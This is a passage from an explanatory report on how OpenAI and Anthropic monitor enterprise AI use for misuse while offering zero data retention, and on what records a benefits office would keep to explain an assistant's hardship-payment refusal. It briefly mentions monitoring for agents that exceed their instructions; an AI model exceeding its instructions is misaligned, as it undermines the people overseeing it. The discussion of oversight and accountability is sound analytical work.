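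Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that companies found it hard to use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes their objections in more detail. Companies that let another business store their data might have to notify all their customers and change their contracts. Some have strict rules about who may see legal advice or reports on drug safety, and they wanted their own trained staff to examine anything the monitoring flagged. These are reasonable objections from a bank or a hospital, and the benefits office could make them too, since the rule would put another copy of the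 woman's bank statement on someone else's servers.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previews Private Safety Processing, a system that also looks for misuse across several interactions. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine it, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any suspected misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. It also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check how the system worked.

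Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successors for internal applications with zero data retention.

### What the two companies have launched since September

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. On 23 November, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It covers Anthropic's own platform and Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and Anthropic plans to add Microsoft's.

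The name "zero data retention" can mislead because it refers only to what the provider keeps. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, explains that customers must still store prompts and responses for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage and under their own keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored text. If it finds something suspicious, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but only the customer can read the flagged text. The alert gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*), but contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

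OpenAI is also testing a way to keep itself from reading text while its models process it. Prompts and responses stay encrypted inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). A small group of business customers has had access since late November, and OpenAI has set no date for a general release.

Zero data retention also has gaps. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* notes that some OpenAI features, such as stored conversations and uploaded files, have different storage rules, and that data sent to outside tools is subject to their owners' policies. OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. If the benefits office's assistant sent part of the woman's file to an outside search tool, the AI provider's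 promise not to retain data would not cover that copy.

### Whether misuse monitoring helps anyone understand an output

These systems look for attacks, stolen passwords and agents that exceed their instructions. The hardship refusal involves none of these. A caseworker asked an ordinary question and the assistant gave an ordinary-looking answer, so nothing in the exchange would trigger an alert, however unfair the recommendation was.

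Even when an alert arrives, people still have to read the transcripts it flags and explain the outputs themselves. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says Private Safety Processing detects misuse but does not give companies a forensic record, and that OpenAI has never claimed it does. In his view, zero data retention moves the burden of keeping evidence from the provider to the customer. That seems right. If the benefits office assumes its provider has a copy of the records, it may discover during the woman's appeal that nobody does.

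Customer-held storage could still be useful for explanation. An office that has to keep 30 days of prompts and responses for monitoring already has most of what it needs to examine a recent complaint, and it can keep disputed cases for longer. It controls who reads the records, and could require both an appeals officer and an auditor to approve each request. But the text is only as safe as the office's own storage, and the office loses the evidence if it loses its keys. Staff with access could also still read the woman's records out of curiosity.

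Limiting the provider's access also makes faults harder for its engineers to find. Limits on reading conversations slowed Anthropic's search for its server faults in 2025. If the provider can't read any of the text, its engineers will depend on customers to notice a problem and send examples. The office should therefore decide in advance who may share a trail with the provider, and whether to mask it first.

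### The options applied to the hardship payment

The table assumes that the woman appeals after ten weeks and that the office has used only one of the options. Finding out what happened inside the model also requires its weights, whichever option the office chooses.

| Option | What the office still has | Main remaining privacy risk | What happened? | Which part of the input mattered? | What went on inside the model? | How did the model come to be disposed that way? |
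|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data only | Times, model version, caseworker and file version | Shows that she applied; allows monitoring of staff | Partly | Only if the office can rebuild the prompt and file | Only if it can rebuild them | No |
| Redacted text | The trail with her name, and perhaps the date, masked | The clinic payment may remain, and colleagues may recognise her | Mostly | Unreliable if masking removed something that mattered | Unreliable for the same reason | Some clues, if many cases survive |
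| Deletion after 30 days | No text; perhaps counts from earlier tests | A leak during the 30 days | No, unless another system recorded it | Only if the office tested her case in time | No | Only from earlier tests |
| Full text for refusals | Her whole trail | The office holds the most sensitive cases together | Yes, as far as the trail goes | Yes, by rerunning the same model | Possibly, with the weights | Tests on many files can show a tendency, but not its origin in training |
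| Group-level summaries | For example, how many refusals mentioned a missed appointment | Small groups and planted cases | Not in her case | No | No | They can suggest a tendency to test |
| Full text under the office's own keys | Her whole trail, if the office kept it beyond 30 days | Staff with access, or badly configured storage | Yes, as far as the trail goes | Yes, by rerunning the same model | Possibly, with the weights | Tests on many files can show a tendency, but not its origin in training |
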